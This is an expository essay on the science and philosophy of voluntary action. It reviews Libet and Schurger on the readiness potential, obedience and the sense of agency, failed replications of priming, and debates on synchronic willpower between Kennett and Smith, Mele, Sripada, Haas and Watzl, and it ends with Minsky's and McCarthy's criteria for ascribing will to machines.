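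The best-known experiment on self-chosen movement is by the American physiologist Benjamin Libet. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity* (1983), he and his colleagues asked a handful of students to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. The students watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow change in voltage that precedes such movements.

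When the students had not planned the movement, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active, but the students reported feeling the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain begins to prepare a voluntary act about a third of a second before the person is aware of wanting to do it. He thought people could still veto the movement in the time that remained.

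Many critics doubted whether anyone can time an urge so precisely while watching a moving spot. A more basic problem lies in how Libet obtained the readiness potential. It is too faint to see in a single trial, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average what came before. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, showed that this procedure can produce a slow rise even if no decision has yet occurred. Their model describes how a level of activity, *x*, changes over a short time, Δ*t*:

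change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + random noise

*I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Together they hold *x* a little below the threshold for movement until a random fluctuation carries it over. If someone averages a river's levels on the days before each flood, the average will likewise rise towards the flood, even if the river rose and fell only by chance. On this account, the early part of the readiness potential reflects such fluctuations, and the decision to move comes when *x* crosses the threshold, close to the time when Libet's students reported the urge.

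Schurger and colleagues tested this by interrupting people with clicks at unpredictable moments and telling them to press a button as soon as they heard one. If activity drifts up and down by itself, people should respond faster when a click comes while it is high. The fastest responses followed a drift of the expected kind, although the participants could not have been preparing for a click they did not expect.

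The model fits well, but other models can produce a similar curve, and it doesn't prove that conscious decisions cause movements. It does undermine the claim that the brain has already decided half a second earlier. In *Neural Precursors of Decisions that Matter* (2019), Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between two charities. In some trials the choice determined which charity received a large donation, and in others both received the same amount. A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the ones that mattered. Flexing a wrist for no reason may therefore be a poor model for decisions that matter to people, such as whether to refuse a second helping.

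### Whether "internally generated" means anything

The constant push *I* in Schurger's model comes from the experimenter's instruction to move. Libet's students flexed their wrists because a scientist had asked them to, and he left only the timing up to them.

Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain (2010) made this kind of objection in *Action and the Fallacy of the "Internal"*, a reply to a review of the inner frontal lobe by Richard Passingham and colleagues. They argued that every act has causes both inside and outside the agent, so the contrast between internally and externally generated acts has no clear meaning. Calling an act internally generated may mean only that the experimenter does not know what prompted it. The usual comparison also changes several things at once. Someone who chooses freely among four buttons has more options than someone who follows a light, has to settle a conflict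 between those options, and may try to remember earlier presses to avoid seeming repetitive. Any of these differences could explain the extra brain activity.

Passingham and colleagues answered that the term is still useful for acts that no external cue specifies. Their group had evidence that this distinction matters to the brain. They trained monkeys to raise an arm for a peanut. After losing the inner premotor cortex, the monkeys did poorly when they had to move at their own pace, but much better when a tone cued the movement. Laplane's bridge player shows much the same contrast in a person. One can accept these findings without accepting the label. They show that some acts depend heavily on a cue that is present now, while others depend more on the person's own goals and memories. This is a difference of degree, as between eating the nuts because they are there and leaving them alone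 because of last month's resolution. It doesn't require any act to begin without an outside influence.

### Pressing a key on someone's orders

An order differs from other cues because it comes from a person who wants the act done. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2016) asked whether people who obey orders feel less that their actions are their own. Pairs of women took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent could press one key to harm the victim and earn a little money, or another key that did neither. The harm was a small fine in one group and a painful electric shock in another. In some trials the agent chose freely, and in others the experimenter told her which key to press.

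Each press produced a tone after a fraction of a second, and the agent estimated the interval as a measure of agency. Earlier experiments had found that people judge the time between a movement and its result to be shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is an involuntary twitch, an effect called *intentional binding*. In Caspar's experiment, the agents gave longer estimates when they followed orders than when they chose for themselves. In a second experiment, scalp recordings showed a weaker brain response to the tone after ordered presses.

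The title refers to coercion, but the experimenter did not threaten anyone, so the results concern obedience and may not hold for coerced acts like Elizabeth's.

The basic finding has held up fairly well. In *Only Giving Orders?*, Caspar, Axel Cleeremans and Patrick Haggard (2018) found that people who ordered someone else to act also showed a reduced sense of agency, compared with people who acted directly. In *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action and results*, Akyüz and colleagues (2024) again found longer time estimates when people acted under orders.

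It is less clear what the estimates measure. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012), Marc Buehner found that people also judged two events to be closer together in time when a machine pressed the key, provided they believed the press caused the result. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found that binding was about as strong when people did nothing but watch a virtual hand press a button as when they acted themselves. If belief in a causal link is enough, the longer estimates under orders might reflect where people directed their attention. Someone who has just listened to an instruction may be less prepared for the tone.

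Even a perfect measure of the sense of agency would show only how an act feels to the person doing it. Lhermitte's patients said that acts were their own when they did not seem to control them, so a strong feeling of agency is poor evidence of control. Caspar's participants felt less responsible for acts they could have refused, which suggests that a weak feeling of agency does little to excuse an act.

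### Words about old age

Priming experiments seemed to offer the independent test that James's ideo-motor theory lacked, because the experimenter puts the idea into the person's mind. In the most famous experiment, published in 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows gave students jumbled sentences to put in order. For some students, several of the words related to old age, such as "Florida". When the researchers then timed the students walking down the corridor, those who had read the old-age words walked more slowly.

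The reported effects were very large, at *d* = 1.04 in one study and 0.79 in its repetition, though each study had only 30 participants (Replication Index, *Elderly Priming*, 2026). Three years after the studies were reported, Bargh and Chartrand argued that most moment-to-moment mental life must happen without conscious control, because people can exercise it so rarely. In *What have we been priming all these years* (2006), Bargh looked back on 25 years of "rather amazing findings".

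In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking study with more participants and automatic timing instead of a stopwatch, and found no effect. They then misled the experimenters, leading some to expect that students who read the words would walk slowly and others to expect that they would walk fast. The students walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. The experimenters had apparently conveyed their expectations without meaning to, which is also a form of suggestion, though it comes from a person rather than a word.

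Bargh replied that his own experimenters had not known who had read which words. He also suggested that Doyen's sentences contained so many words about old age that participants noticed the theme, and that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. The last objection is weak, since Doyen's team had chosen the words by asking 80 local people what they associated with old age. If Bargh's experimenters did not know who had read which words, their expectations cannot explain the 1996 result, but chance is a plausible explanation because the samples were so small.

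Replication Index, the blog of a long-standing critic of such research, also combined the 15 tests of elderly priming available in 2012. After a correction for unpublished failures, the average effect was *d* = 0.42, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. The critic estimates that if the true effect were that size, a study of 30 people would succeed about one time in five, and two in a row would succeed about 4 per cent of the time. Some of the 15 tests had already failed, but the researchers had presented them as evidence that priming works only under certain conditions. The analysis is informal, and the correction is uncertain with so few studies. A much larger meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues (2023), covering many kinds of prime, provides stronger evidence. Replication Index reports that the preregistered studies in that meta-analysis, whose plans were fixed in advance,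 showed an average effect of only *d* = 0.02.

There is little reason, then, to believe that a few words can change how people walk without their noticing. A word such as "Florida" would have to make people think of old age, and then of slowness, and that thought would have to slow their legs. Cues may still trigger acts more directly, as when the dieter sees a dish of nuts and reaches for it, a movement he or she has made thousands of times.

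### How much of an ordinary day

The remaining evidence supports a narrower claim than Bargh's, that familiar objects and signals prompt practised movements and healthy people usually keep the inappropriate ones in check. If priming had worked as he believed, almost any act might be triggered by a cue, and nobody could tell which ones were. Iaccarino and colleagues report a study in which boys without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder also used objects around them, but less often and later than boys with the disorder.

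In *How habitual is everyday life?* (2025), Amanda Rebar and colleagues tried to measure how common such prompting is. They messaged 105 people six times a day for a week to ask what they were doing. By the participants' own ratings, habit had prompted about 65 per cent of what they did. Of all their behaviour, 46 per cent was both prompted by habit and in line with what they intended, which leaves roughly a fifth that habit prompted without a matching intention.

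Most of an ordinary day may consist of acts that began without a decision, but many of these acts still meet the strong standard because they serve the person's aims. Absent-minded eating against a resolution belongs to the smaller group that doesn't. These figures depend on people's reports of their own intentions, which may be unreliable, since Lhermitte's patients also said they had meant to light the candle.

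## The puzzle of willpower and the divided-mind account since 1996

A person can eat from a dish without noticing, as long as the dish is familiar and nothing opposes the movement. Refusing food that one badly wants is harder to explain, because people usually do what they most want. In 1996 the philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith asked how anyone can resist a desire while it is their strongest. Chandra Sripada later answered that people can do so because their motives come from two separate systems in the mind. His critics have tried to explain willpower without that division, or have denied that anyone ever resists their strongest desire.

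### Sally and the key lime pie

In *How is Willpower Possible?*, Sripada (2012) sets out the puzzle with the example of Sally, a dieter who is at dinner with friends when the dessert trolley arrives. The puzzle depends on the Law of Desire, according to which a person who most desires to do something and believes she is free to do it will do it, provided she does anything intentionally.

Suppose that Sally wants a slice of key lime pie more than anything else. According to the law, she will eat it and will not try to stop herself, because she wants the pie more than she wants to stop. If she wants to keep to her diet even more than she wants the pie, she will keep to it without needing willpower. Willpower therefore seems either impossible or unnecessary.

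The puzzle concerns only *synchronic* self-control, which means resisting a desire while it is active. If Sally had asked the waiter beforehand not to bring the trolley, she would have done what she most wanted at the time.

The law is not quite true, because a footballer who most wants to score from a penalty may kick the ball intentionally and miss. Philosophers can fix this by restating the law in terms of what people *try* to do, but they also have to say what "most wants" means. Some economists define a person's preferences by her choices. By that definition, Sally must have preferred whatever she ended up doing, and nobody could resist their strongest desire. Watzl's *Self-control, attention, and how to live without special motivational powers* rejects the definition because preferences are supposed to explain choices, not summarise them. Most writers on the puzzle take a desire's strength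 to be its power to produce action, which may differ from how intense it feels. The law is then a real claim about the mind, but testing it requires some way to tell how strong a desire is before the person acts.

### Thoughts that simply occur

Kennett and Smith's example comes from a children's story by Arnold Lobel in which Frog and Toad cannot stop eating cookies. They care more about their health than about immediate pleasure, and they know that more cookies will not make them healthy. But the sight and smell of the cookies make the pleasure vivid, so at that moment they most want to eat another.

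Kennett and Smith then imagine that Frog and Toad, without trying to, picture the cookies as lumps of fat curdling in their stomachs. The thought removes their desire, and they stop eating. This does not break the Law of Desire, which applies only to what people do intentionally. It is not just luck either, because Frog and Toad are disposed to have such thoughts at such times, perhaps by nature or because they trained themselves earlier. Kennett and Smith conclude that all synchronic self-control works like this, because someone whose strongest desire is to eat has no stronger desire that could lead them to resist.

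Sripada agrees that such thoughts sometimes help, but he denies that having them is the same as using willpower. People choose to use willpower, and others often take that choice as a sign of what the person cares about. Frog might tell himself to squash his desire with all his might, which would be odd if he could only wait for a helpful thought. Resisting also feels like doing something. People can easily tell daydreaming from adding two large numbers, so Kennett and Smith need to explain why people would be mistaken in thinking that resisting is something they do.

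The appeal to feeling is weak if Dewey was right that people feel effort whenever two of their activities interfere with each other. Watzl has a better objection. People often stop thinking about a temptation by moving their attention, which they can do on purpose, as when they follow a quiet flute through a loud orchestra. Kennett and Smith would have to say that people lose this ability, or never use it, when they are tempted.

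### Ian and the television

Alfred Mele had proposed an answer in 1987 that treats self-control as something people do. In his example, Ian is watching golf on television and thinks that he ought to get back to work. He promises himself that he will stop at the next commercial break, but the break comes and goes. He then tells himself, "Get off your butt, Ian, and paint that shed!", turns off the television and goes outside.

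Mele points out that Ian can talk to himself while watching golf, though he cannot paint the shed while watching. His wish to order himself to paint therefore competes directly only with a wish not to give that order. He can give it even while he most wants to keep watching, and the order can then change what he most wants.

But the order threatens Ian's viewing, so his desire to watch should make him want to keep quiet. Mele replies that a desire does not always pass on its full strength in this way, because much depends on what the person is attending to. Ian is attending to the golf, not to the risk of speaking. When he thinks of giving the order, he may be picturing his wife's surprise at the freshly painted shed.

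Sripada finds it odd to explain self-control by such a narrow focus, since people usually think they resist temptation by taking a wider view. His main objection is that Mele treats self-control as a side action that accompanies giving in. Ian is already watching when he gives the order, and Sally would already have to be on her way to the pie. Sripada thinks people can also resist temptation from the start.

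Mele did allow for people who have not yet begun to give in. It takes time to act on a desire, so a driver who is about to turn left can still stop if a dog runs into his path, and a man with a cookie in his hand may tell himself to stop before he starts to eat. Sripada treats such cases as interrupted actions, which seems strained if the man has not moved. But Julia Haas, in *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?*, agrees with Sripada that Mele cannot explain how someone could resist for several minutes while the same desire remained the strongest throughout, because in Mele's account the order to stop works by changing which desire is strongest.

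### Mike and the Labrador

Sripada's example of such prolonged resistance is Mike, who has been afraid of dogs since a blond Labrador bit him as a child. His boss, Helen, has invited him to dinner, and he hopes to persuade her to let him lead a new project. A large blond Labrador comes in and paws at his legs. More than anything, Mike wants to run out of the room, but he judges that this would cause a scene. He forces himself to stay on the sofa until Helen notices his discomfort and takes the dog away a few minutes later.

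Sripada calls this *full-blooded* willpower and gives three conditions for it:

1. For some period, which may be long, a person's strongest desire goes against their judgement of what is best, all things considered.
2. While that desire is still the strongest, the person intentionally uses willpower, and this prevents them from acting on the desire.
3. At no time during the period does the person do anything, or start to do anything, that serves the desire.

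To explain how this is possible, he divides motivation into two systems. Through the *deliberative* system, a person weighs reasons, judges what to do and forms a desire to do it. The *emotional* system includes fear, anger, hunger and cravings. The surroundings trigger it automatically, and the resulting desires persist even when the person judges them mistaken. Mike, for example, cannot stop wanting to run simply by deciding that he ought to stay.

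Two systems are not enough to solve the puzzle, because the stronger desire might still win whichever system it came from. Sripada therefore adds thesis M, according to which only motives within the deliberative system count for or against using willpower. Sally's craving cannot count as a motive against resisting the pie, even though it can make her want it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Sally's craving for pie has a strength of 10 and her desire to keep to her diet has a strength of 7. In a direct contest she would eat the pie. Suppose that her deliberative system also contains a desire of strength 4 to avoid the effort of resisting. By thesis M, she uses willpower because her desire to keep to her diet is stronger than her desire to avoid the effort. If her willpower can hold back any craving of up to 12, she leaves the pie alone even though her craving is still at 10. William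 James thought that effort could tip the balance against a temptation, but he could not say why a person makes the effort. Sripada's explanation is that the person's deliberative motives favour making it.

Thesis M concerns only whether people try to resist, so it still allows cravings to affect self-control in other ways. Sripada imagines a woman named Jill who resists salty snacks every afternoon. One day, after missing breakfast and lunch, she tries to resist as usual but fails. In another example, a man named Jack expects to give in to a pie after a miserable struggle, so he decides not to struggle and eats it all. Sripada says that Jack's motive for not resisting is a desire to avoid the misery, and that this desire belongs to the deliberative system.

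Jack's case makes thesis M hard to test. A stronger craving is usually more unpleasant to resist, and people can consider that unpleasantness when they deliberate. They would therefore be less willing to resist strong cravings whether or not thesis M is true.

Richard Holton had proposed a related account in 2009, in which people use willpower to maintain *resolutions*, intentions they form in order to withstand later temptations. Sripada regards this as another kind of divided-mind account, because in effect only resolutions can motivate willpower. Unlike Sripada, Holton thinks someone can resolve to do something without judging that it is the thing to do. He therefore distinguishes akrasia from weakness of will, which he takes to be failing to keep a resolution.

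### How a weaker desire could win

A defender of the Law of Desire might object that Sripada has not solved the puzzle, because the two systems produce competing desires and the stronger should still prevail. Sripada replies that the law applies only when desires compete through their own powers, such as drawing attention to something or making it look appealing. When someone uses willpower, a weaker desire sets off a separate regulatory process, and the outcome depends on how powerful that process is.

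Sripada borrows a comparison from Randolph Clarke, who gave the law its name in 1994. If two jets of air blow at a ping-pong ball from opposite sides, the ball should move away from the stronger jet. But if the table slopes steeply enough towards the stronger jet, the ball will roll towards it. He thinks regulation helps a weaker desire in the same way that the slope helps the weaker jet.

The defender might answer that the power of the regulatory process belongs to the desire that set it off, which would make that desire the stronger one after all. Sripada replies that a man who wants to lift a heavy load can press a button on a forklift, but the power to lift the load belongs to the forklift, not to his desire. He also imagines that Sally resists a pie on Monday. On Tuesday someone secretly gives her a pill that weakens her regulatory systems, and although she wants to diet just as much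 and tries in the same way, she gives in. It would be wrong to say that her desire to diet had become weaker.

These examples show that a desire can have effects greater than its own strength, but they do not explain how the weaker desire set off the process. The forklift driver had no stronger desire to leave the button alone, but Sally has a stronger desire that conflicts with resisting, and only thesis M explains why that desire does not stop her from trying.

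It also matters whether the regulatory process weakens the craving. Sripada describes a gambler who weakens his desire to enter a casino by picturing it as a dingy dungeon instead of an exciting place. If Sally weakens her craving in this way, her desire to diet may become her strongest desire, and Mele's account would be enough to explain why she resists. Full-blooded willpower requires her to block the action while the craving keeps its strength. Sripada thinks people do this when they leave a bad itch unscratched. He compares the blocked desire to a porcelain vase, which is still fragile when wrapped in packaging.

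### Whether Sally is the one who resists

Sripada thinks an act belongs to a person if it reflects at least some of what they care about, and that using willpower almost always does. This is his answer to the worry that if one part of Sally's mind blocks a desire in another, the part resisted the pie and Sally did not. He replies that nobody brings all of their motives to bear on any act. His example is a selfish man who forgets his wife's birthday because his memory failed to supply the date in time. People still blame the man and not his memory, because the forgetting reflects how little he cares about her.

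This standard is so easy to meet that giving in usually meets it too. Sally may care about good food and enjoying an evening with her friends, so eating the pie would also be her own act. Aristotle would have agreed, since he held that the soul as a whole acts voluntarily whichever part prevails. But the standard gives no reason to think Sally is more truly herself when she resists.

Haas objects that Sripada has no rule for settling disagreements between the two systems, so Sally might decide both to eat the pie and not to eat it, and try to do both. This seems too harsh, because in Sripada's account whether she eats the pie depends on whether the regulatory process holds back her craving.

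### Brain scans and a fire escape

Sripada also cites brain-imaging evidence for his account. In several dozen studies, researchers taught people to control their reactions to frightening or disgusting pictures, for instance by reinterpreting a picture or viewing it as a detached observer would. The participants then viewed new pictures in a scanner. Just before each one, they received a signal either to control their reaction or just to look. When they controlled their reactions, they relied on a network mainly in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. More activity there went with less activity in regions involved in emotion, less negative feeling and weaker skin responses.

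Sripada concludes that the participants controlled their reactions intentionally, because they did so only when they saw the signal. This conclusion is reasonable, but it does not refute Kennett and Smith, who denied only that people can intentionally resist their *strongest* desire. The participants' strongest desire may have been to follow the instructions.

Sripada's evidence that people can hold out against their strongest desire comes from exposure therapy, in which people with phobias repeatedly face what they fear. He describes Paul, a 35-year-old man so afraid of heights that he turned down his dream job because the office could be reached only by a glass lift. In weekly hour-long sessions, Paul's therapist exposes him to heights and tells him not to try to reduce his fear. Paul rates his distress from 0 to 100, and the therapist keeps it at around 70 to 80 for most of each session.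 After a dozen sessions, Paul climbs down the fire escape of a 20-storey building in a safety harness. Sripada cites Paul's history, his high ratings and how extreme the task is to argue that his strongest desire is to get away from the heights, yet Paul never acts on it.

Sripada's remaining arguments are more theoretical. He claims that people use willpower to support their judgement and never to support a temptation. It would be bizarre for a man who most wanted to keep to his diet to use willpower to make himself eat cake. According to Thesis M, only the deliberative system can use willpower, which explains the difference. Sripada also notes that many psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one that can override it. He suggests that this design would be useful because an animal could rely on the fast system when it had little time and correct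 it when it had more.

This supports the idea that the mind contains more than one process, but not necessarily that it is divided between reason and emotion. The two-controller models of habit and planning, for example, do not divide it that way.

### Mele's reply

In 2013 Mele replied that the evidence from exposure therapy is compatible with his view. He holds that when people successfully resist their strongest desire, they change the balance of their motives, so that by the time they act, they most want to do what they are doing. On this view, Paul is terrified as he climbs down, but he wants to continue at least slightly more than he wants to stop.

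Mele argues that Paul's history is poor evidence of what he wants while he is on the fire escape. A man who once refused to use an enclosed lift is now climbing down the outside of a tall building, so the therapy has evidently changed him. His distress ratings are not much better, because they measure how bad he feels rather than how strongly he is moved to stop. Patients in exposure therapy learn not to treat a racing heart as a sign of real danger. If motives could be measured, Paul might have a motive of strength 51 to take the next step and one of 49 not to, or the other way round, and his distress ratings could be the same in both cases.

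People may also be unable to judge the strength of their own desires. Mele cites a 2012 study in which Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues asked people about the desires they experienced. When people made no effort to resist desires they had rated "irresistible", they acted on only 71 per cent of them. When they did make an effort, they successfully resisted 74 per cent.

Mele also denies that people use willpower only in support of their judgement. He describes a boy named Bruce who joins friends in breaking into a neighbour's house, although he judges it best not to. Bruce masters his fear and picks the lock. He seems to use willpower to carry out a plan he thinks is wrong. Sripada could deny that this is willpower, but then his claim about its purpose would be true only by definition. Mele suggests that Sripada could instead accept that intentions and decisions, as well as judgements, can set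 off the regulatory process.

Bruce's case also makes thesis M less plausible, because it suggests the two systems are less separate than Sripada thinks. Mele raises the same doubt about a smoker who has judged it best to quit but is tempted to smoke at a stressful time. Sripada accepts that one desire can weaken another, so it is unclear why the desire to smoke could not weaken the desire to resist.

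Mele said he was open to the possibility that a weaker desire sometimes wins, and he did not claim to have shown that Sripada is wrong. He thought researchers should look for better evidence, but such evidence may be hard to find. If the pill in Sripada's example made Sally give in, Sripada would say that her willpower could no longer hold back the craving, while Mele could say that her efforts no longer changed what she most wanted.

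### What people call self-control

Sripada and Mele also disagree about whether common sense supports full-blooded willpower. Irving, Bridges and colleagues (2022), in *Will-powered*, studied the related question of what people ordinarily count as self-control. Researchers generally recognise two kinds: using willpower against a present temptation, and carrying out a plan to avoid a future one. Irving and colleagues suspected that planning seems to count only because people usually need willpower to carry out their plans, so they designed experiments that varied planning and willpower separately.

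In four experiments with different kinds of temptation, people's judgements of self-control depended on willpower, not planning. The researchers also used a case based on Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. In the final experiment, judgements of a planner's self-control depended on whether she used willpower when she began the plan and when she followed it through.

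These results suggest that resisting in the moment is central to the ordinary idea of self-control, which makes it harder to explain self-control mainly by planning ahead. They are weaker evidence for Sripada's account, because people can think that self-control requires resisting a present temptation without thinking that the temptation was the person's *strongest* desire. Even if they did think so, they might be wrong about how the mind works.

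### Only one system at a time

Haas accepts that the mind contains several systems but thinks this makes resisting one's strongest desire impossible. She argues that philosophers should not choose between accounts of self-control by intuition alone, since each can be made consistent and fairly plausible. She thinks their accounts should fit the best scientific models of decision-making. In her view, those models contain at least three systems: the planning and habit controllers, which she calls the deliberative and habitual systems, and a hardwired system that makes animals approach rewards and avoid threats.

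As in the model of Daw and colleagues, the least uncertain system determines what the options are worth. Haas takes this to mean the others are switched off. Suppose Sally's deliberative system would favour fruit and her habitual system pie. If the habitual system wins because the situation is familiar, she chooses the pie, and the deliberative system cannot override it. If the deliberative system wins, she chooses the fruit and has no stronger desire to overcome. Haas concludes that people can control very strong desires but not their strongest one.

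This argument depends on how Haas translates "strongest desire". She replaces it with whatever the winning system values most, so once that system has won, nothing else can count as the strongest desire. Her translation also does not fit what resisting is like. Mike goes on wanting to run while he sits on the sofa, and someone who refuses a dessert may crave it all evening. If the losing system were switched off, it would be hard to explain why the desire persists.

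### Attention instead of a second system

Watzl thinks that people can intentionally resist what they most want, but that they need only one system of motives to do it. His example is Christina, who has planned to go for a run and then eat a salad. On her way home she passes a bakery window and wants a cookie more than she wants to run.

Watzl argues that a preference leads to action only through what a person attends to. Christina's preference for the cookie draws her attention to where it is and how good it would taste, and this leads her to act. But people also have preferences about what to attend to, so Christina can want the cookie most and still prefer to think about something else. If she then turns her attention away because she believes she ought to run, she intentionally breaks the link between wanting the cookie and eating it. She can do this before she takes a step towards the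 shop, so Watzl thinks his account allows for full-blooded willpower.

Some experimental evidence supports the role he gives to attention. He cites a 2010 study by Ian Krajbich and colleagues in which the time people spent looking at each of two images largely predicted which one they chose. Looking time still had a large effect when the researchers controlled for how much people liked the images.

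Watzl also draws on experiments that Walter Mischel began in the 1960s. Children could eat one treat immediately or wait and get two. Those who repeated to themselves that they would get two cookies later gave in sooner than children without a strategy, presumably because they were still thinking about cookies. Children waited longer if they thought about something fun, or about the cookie's shape or colour rather than its taste. James had said that people resist temptation by keeping the better course firmly in mind, and Mischel's results suggest that this can backfire. The drunkard in James's example may do better than the children because the thought of "being a drunkard" does not make brandy more appealing.

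The weak point in Watzl's argument resembles the problem of Ian and the television. If Christina most wants the cookie, it is not obvious why she would act on a preference about attention when doing so means giving up the cookie. Watzl compares her to a supermarket shopper who wants a cookie more than laundry detergent but would rather look for the detergent because she has not found it yet. This shows that preferences about attention can differ from preferences about action. But the shopper can have both the cookie and the detergent, whereas Christina can't act on her preference about attention and still have the cookie.

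Paul's climb is a useful test of the account because his therapist has told him not to distract himself from his fear. Watzl could say that Paul concentrates on the next step while still feeling afraid. This would explain how he keeps going, and it would not require his fear and his judgement to belong to separate systems.

Watzl does not think the feeling of effort shows otherwise. He suggests that resisting feels hard because people are unsure it will work, their attention keeps returning to the temptation, and they are aware of what they are giving up.

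### Many small acts of control

Watzl explains self-control by attention alone, but Sripada (2021), in *The atoms of self-control*, argues that attention is only one of several means people use. He compares self-control to a charioteer controlling a team of horses. Philosophers have written a great deal about the charioteer, who stands for reason, and the horses, which stand for desires and emotions, but much less about the reins, which stand for the means of control.

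Sripada looks for the means of control in laboratory tasks that require people to override a spontaneous response. In the Stroop task, people see the name of a colour printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink colour instead of reading the word. In another task, they press a button for every letter except X. Since X appears only about one time in ten, they get used to pressing and have to stop themselves when it comes up. In a third, they learn pairs of words such as "roach" and "ordeal", and later have to look at the first word without thinking of the second.

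He calls the spontaneous tendencies in these tasks *response pulses*. They usually last a fraction of a second, and they arise regardless of what the person is trying to do. Even after hundreds of trials, people still feel pulled towards the wrong response. They can prevent that response by stopping a movement, redirecting their attention or suppressing a memory or thought. Stopping a movement is a separate process, not just a failure to start one, so it may work even when people cannot take their mind off what tempts them.

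An emotion or craving can last for minutes or hours, but Sripada thinks it influences action largely by producing a stream of these pulses. Self-control is a skilled series of small actions that block them, rather than one continuous effort. To stay on the sofa, Mike might tense his legs to keep them still, turn his attention back to Helen, push away the memory of being bitten, and then do it all again as his fear returns.

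This explains much better than the 2012 account how someone can resist for several minutes. It also makes the claim that Mike's desire to run is his strongest throughout less clear. If his fear works mainly through many brief impulses, each of which he can block, there may be no single strength to compare with that of his desire to stay. The laboratory tasks cannot settle this, because the participants presumably want to follow the instructions and have no strong desire to read the word or press the button.

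Juan Pablo Bermúdez also treats self-control as a skill. This helps explain why some people are better at it than others, and why it matters whether a child knows to think about something other than the cookie. But having a skill does not explain why someone uses it. Someone who knows how to resist a slice of pie still needs a motive to begin. Kennett and Smith, Mele and Sripada disagree about whether that motive can be weaker than the craving.

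## Attributing will to machines: criteria proposed since the 1960s

Philosophers who argue about how Sally resists a slice of pie all assume that she has desires and can act on them, but whether machines have desires or can act on them is disputed. Computer scientists have proposed criteria for will in machines since the 1960s, and philosophers now argue over whether language models meet any of them. A thermostat can meet the loosest of these criteria, while the person who proposed one of the strictest thinks that no language model meets it.

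### Why people feel uncompelled

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky tried to explain why people believe they have a will. He observed that anyone who thoroughly understands a program feels no urge to credit it with volition. People understand themselves much less well. When asked how their minds work, he thought, they consult a simplified model of themselves in which they know the rules for some areas but not others. They could attribute the rest to chance, but being at the mercy of chance seems no more dignified than being controlled by rules, so they attribute it to a will. They can never say anything definite about this will, because whenever they notice a regularity, they assign it to the area governed by rules.

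Minsky guessed that this resistance to rules begins in childhood, when people learn to recognise and dislike compulsion. He thought that when they later hear that laws control their behaviour, they mistake this for more compulsion. Stephen Morse later criticised much the same confusion between causing and compelling. A dieter who learns that his brain caused him to refuse nuts may feel as if someone else had pulled his hand away.

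This is only a conjecture, and explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. The conjecture provides no criterion for will in machines, but it casts doubt on treating a machine's conviction that it has free will as evidence. Minsky expected intelligent machines to be as stubborn as people about free will, and he thought their conviction would reveal only how they modelled themselves. A language model's claim to choose freely may not reveal even that, because the model has learned from writing in which people insist that they choose freely.

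### A program that compares its options

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs and intentions to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it does about a person. This could apply even to a program whose every instruction one has read. In his view, a thermostat can have beliefs. Someone with a full listing of a program may still be unable to observe its current state, and simulating it might be a billion times too slow, so it may be more useful to suppose that the program knows what a customer wants and can provide it, but won't.

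McCarthy called an output deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. This criterion works well for the dish of nuts. The neighbour would have pushed the dieter's hand into the dish whatever the dieter intended. The absent-minded eater would have eaten the nuts whether or not he had resolved to diet. But the dieter who refused the nuts would have eaten them if he had not resolved to diet.

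The test depends on what else would change along with the intention. McCarthy imagines two ski instructors who disagree about whether a pupil fell because he did not bend his knees. They can settle the question because they share a theory of skiing in which the bend of the knees can change while everything else stays the same. There is no such widely accepted theory of a person's intentions, let alone a language model's.

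McCarthy (2000) asked how a deterministic program can be able to do something that it will not do. His method is to disconnect the program from its outputs and ask whether any sequence of signals sent in its place would produce the result. By this test, a chess program can make a move that lets its opponent give checkmate, even if the way it scores moves ensures that it never makes that move.

Whether a person can do something depends on where one makes the break. If it is at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some movement of the joints would achieve it. If it is at the nerves leading to his muscles, he can't, but he can ride a unicycle without ever having learned. McCarthy thought that no single notion of "can" was best. The choice of break matters for excusing patients with utilization behaviour, who can leave the matches alone if the break is at the nerves, but perhaps not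 if it is further inside the brain. The question of whether someone could have stopped is therefore incomplete unless one specifies what to hold fixed.

McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, proposed a minimal criterion for free will. A system must work out the consequences of alternative actions and then do the one whose consequences it prefers. For two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂, the rule is:

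Choose *a*₁ if you prefer Result(*a*₁) to Result(*a*₂); otherwise choose *a*₂.

In McCarthy's example, one action would leave greedy John with $2 million and the other with $1 million, so John takes the first. The outcome is determined, but John reaches it by considering two possible futures without yet knowing which will occur. McCarthy thought that this stage produces the sensation of free will.

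Chess programs meet this criterion, but a blink reflex does not. A noughts and crosses program meets it if it works out where each move leads, but not if it looks up the same moves in a table, although both programs would play identical games. The criterion therefore concerns a system's internal structure and not just its behaviour. McCarthy suggested testing apes by letting them push a prize left or right through six baffles, which can be set in 64 ways. An ape that trained on 32 settings and then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error would probably be predicting where the prize would go.

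This criterion separates planned acts from cue-triggered ones, much as psychologists separate the planning controller from the habit controller. It does not identify acts of resistance. A dieter who deliberates about breaking his diet and then breaks it meets the criterion, but one who refuses nuts out of habit does not. The criterion also builds in the Law of Desire, because the system always does what it prefers. McCarthy noticed that people sometimes restrict their own choices for fear that their preferences will change, but found this too difficult to formalise.

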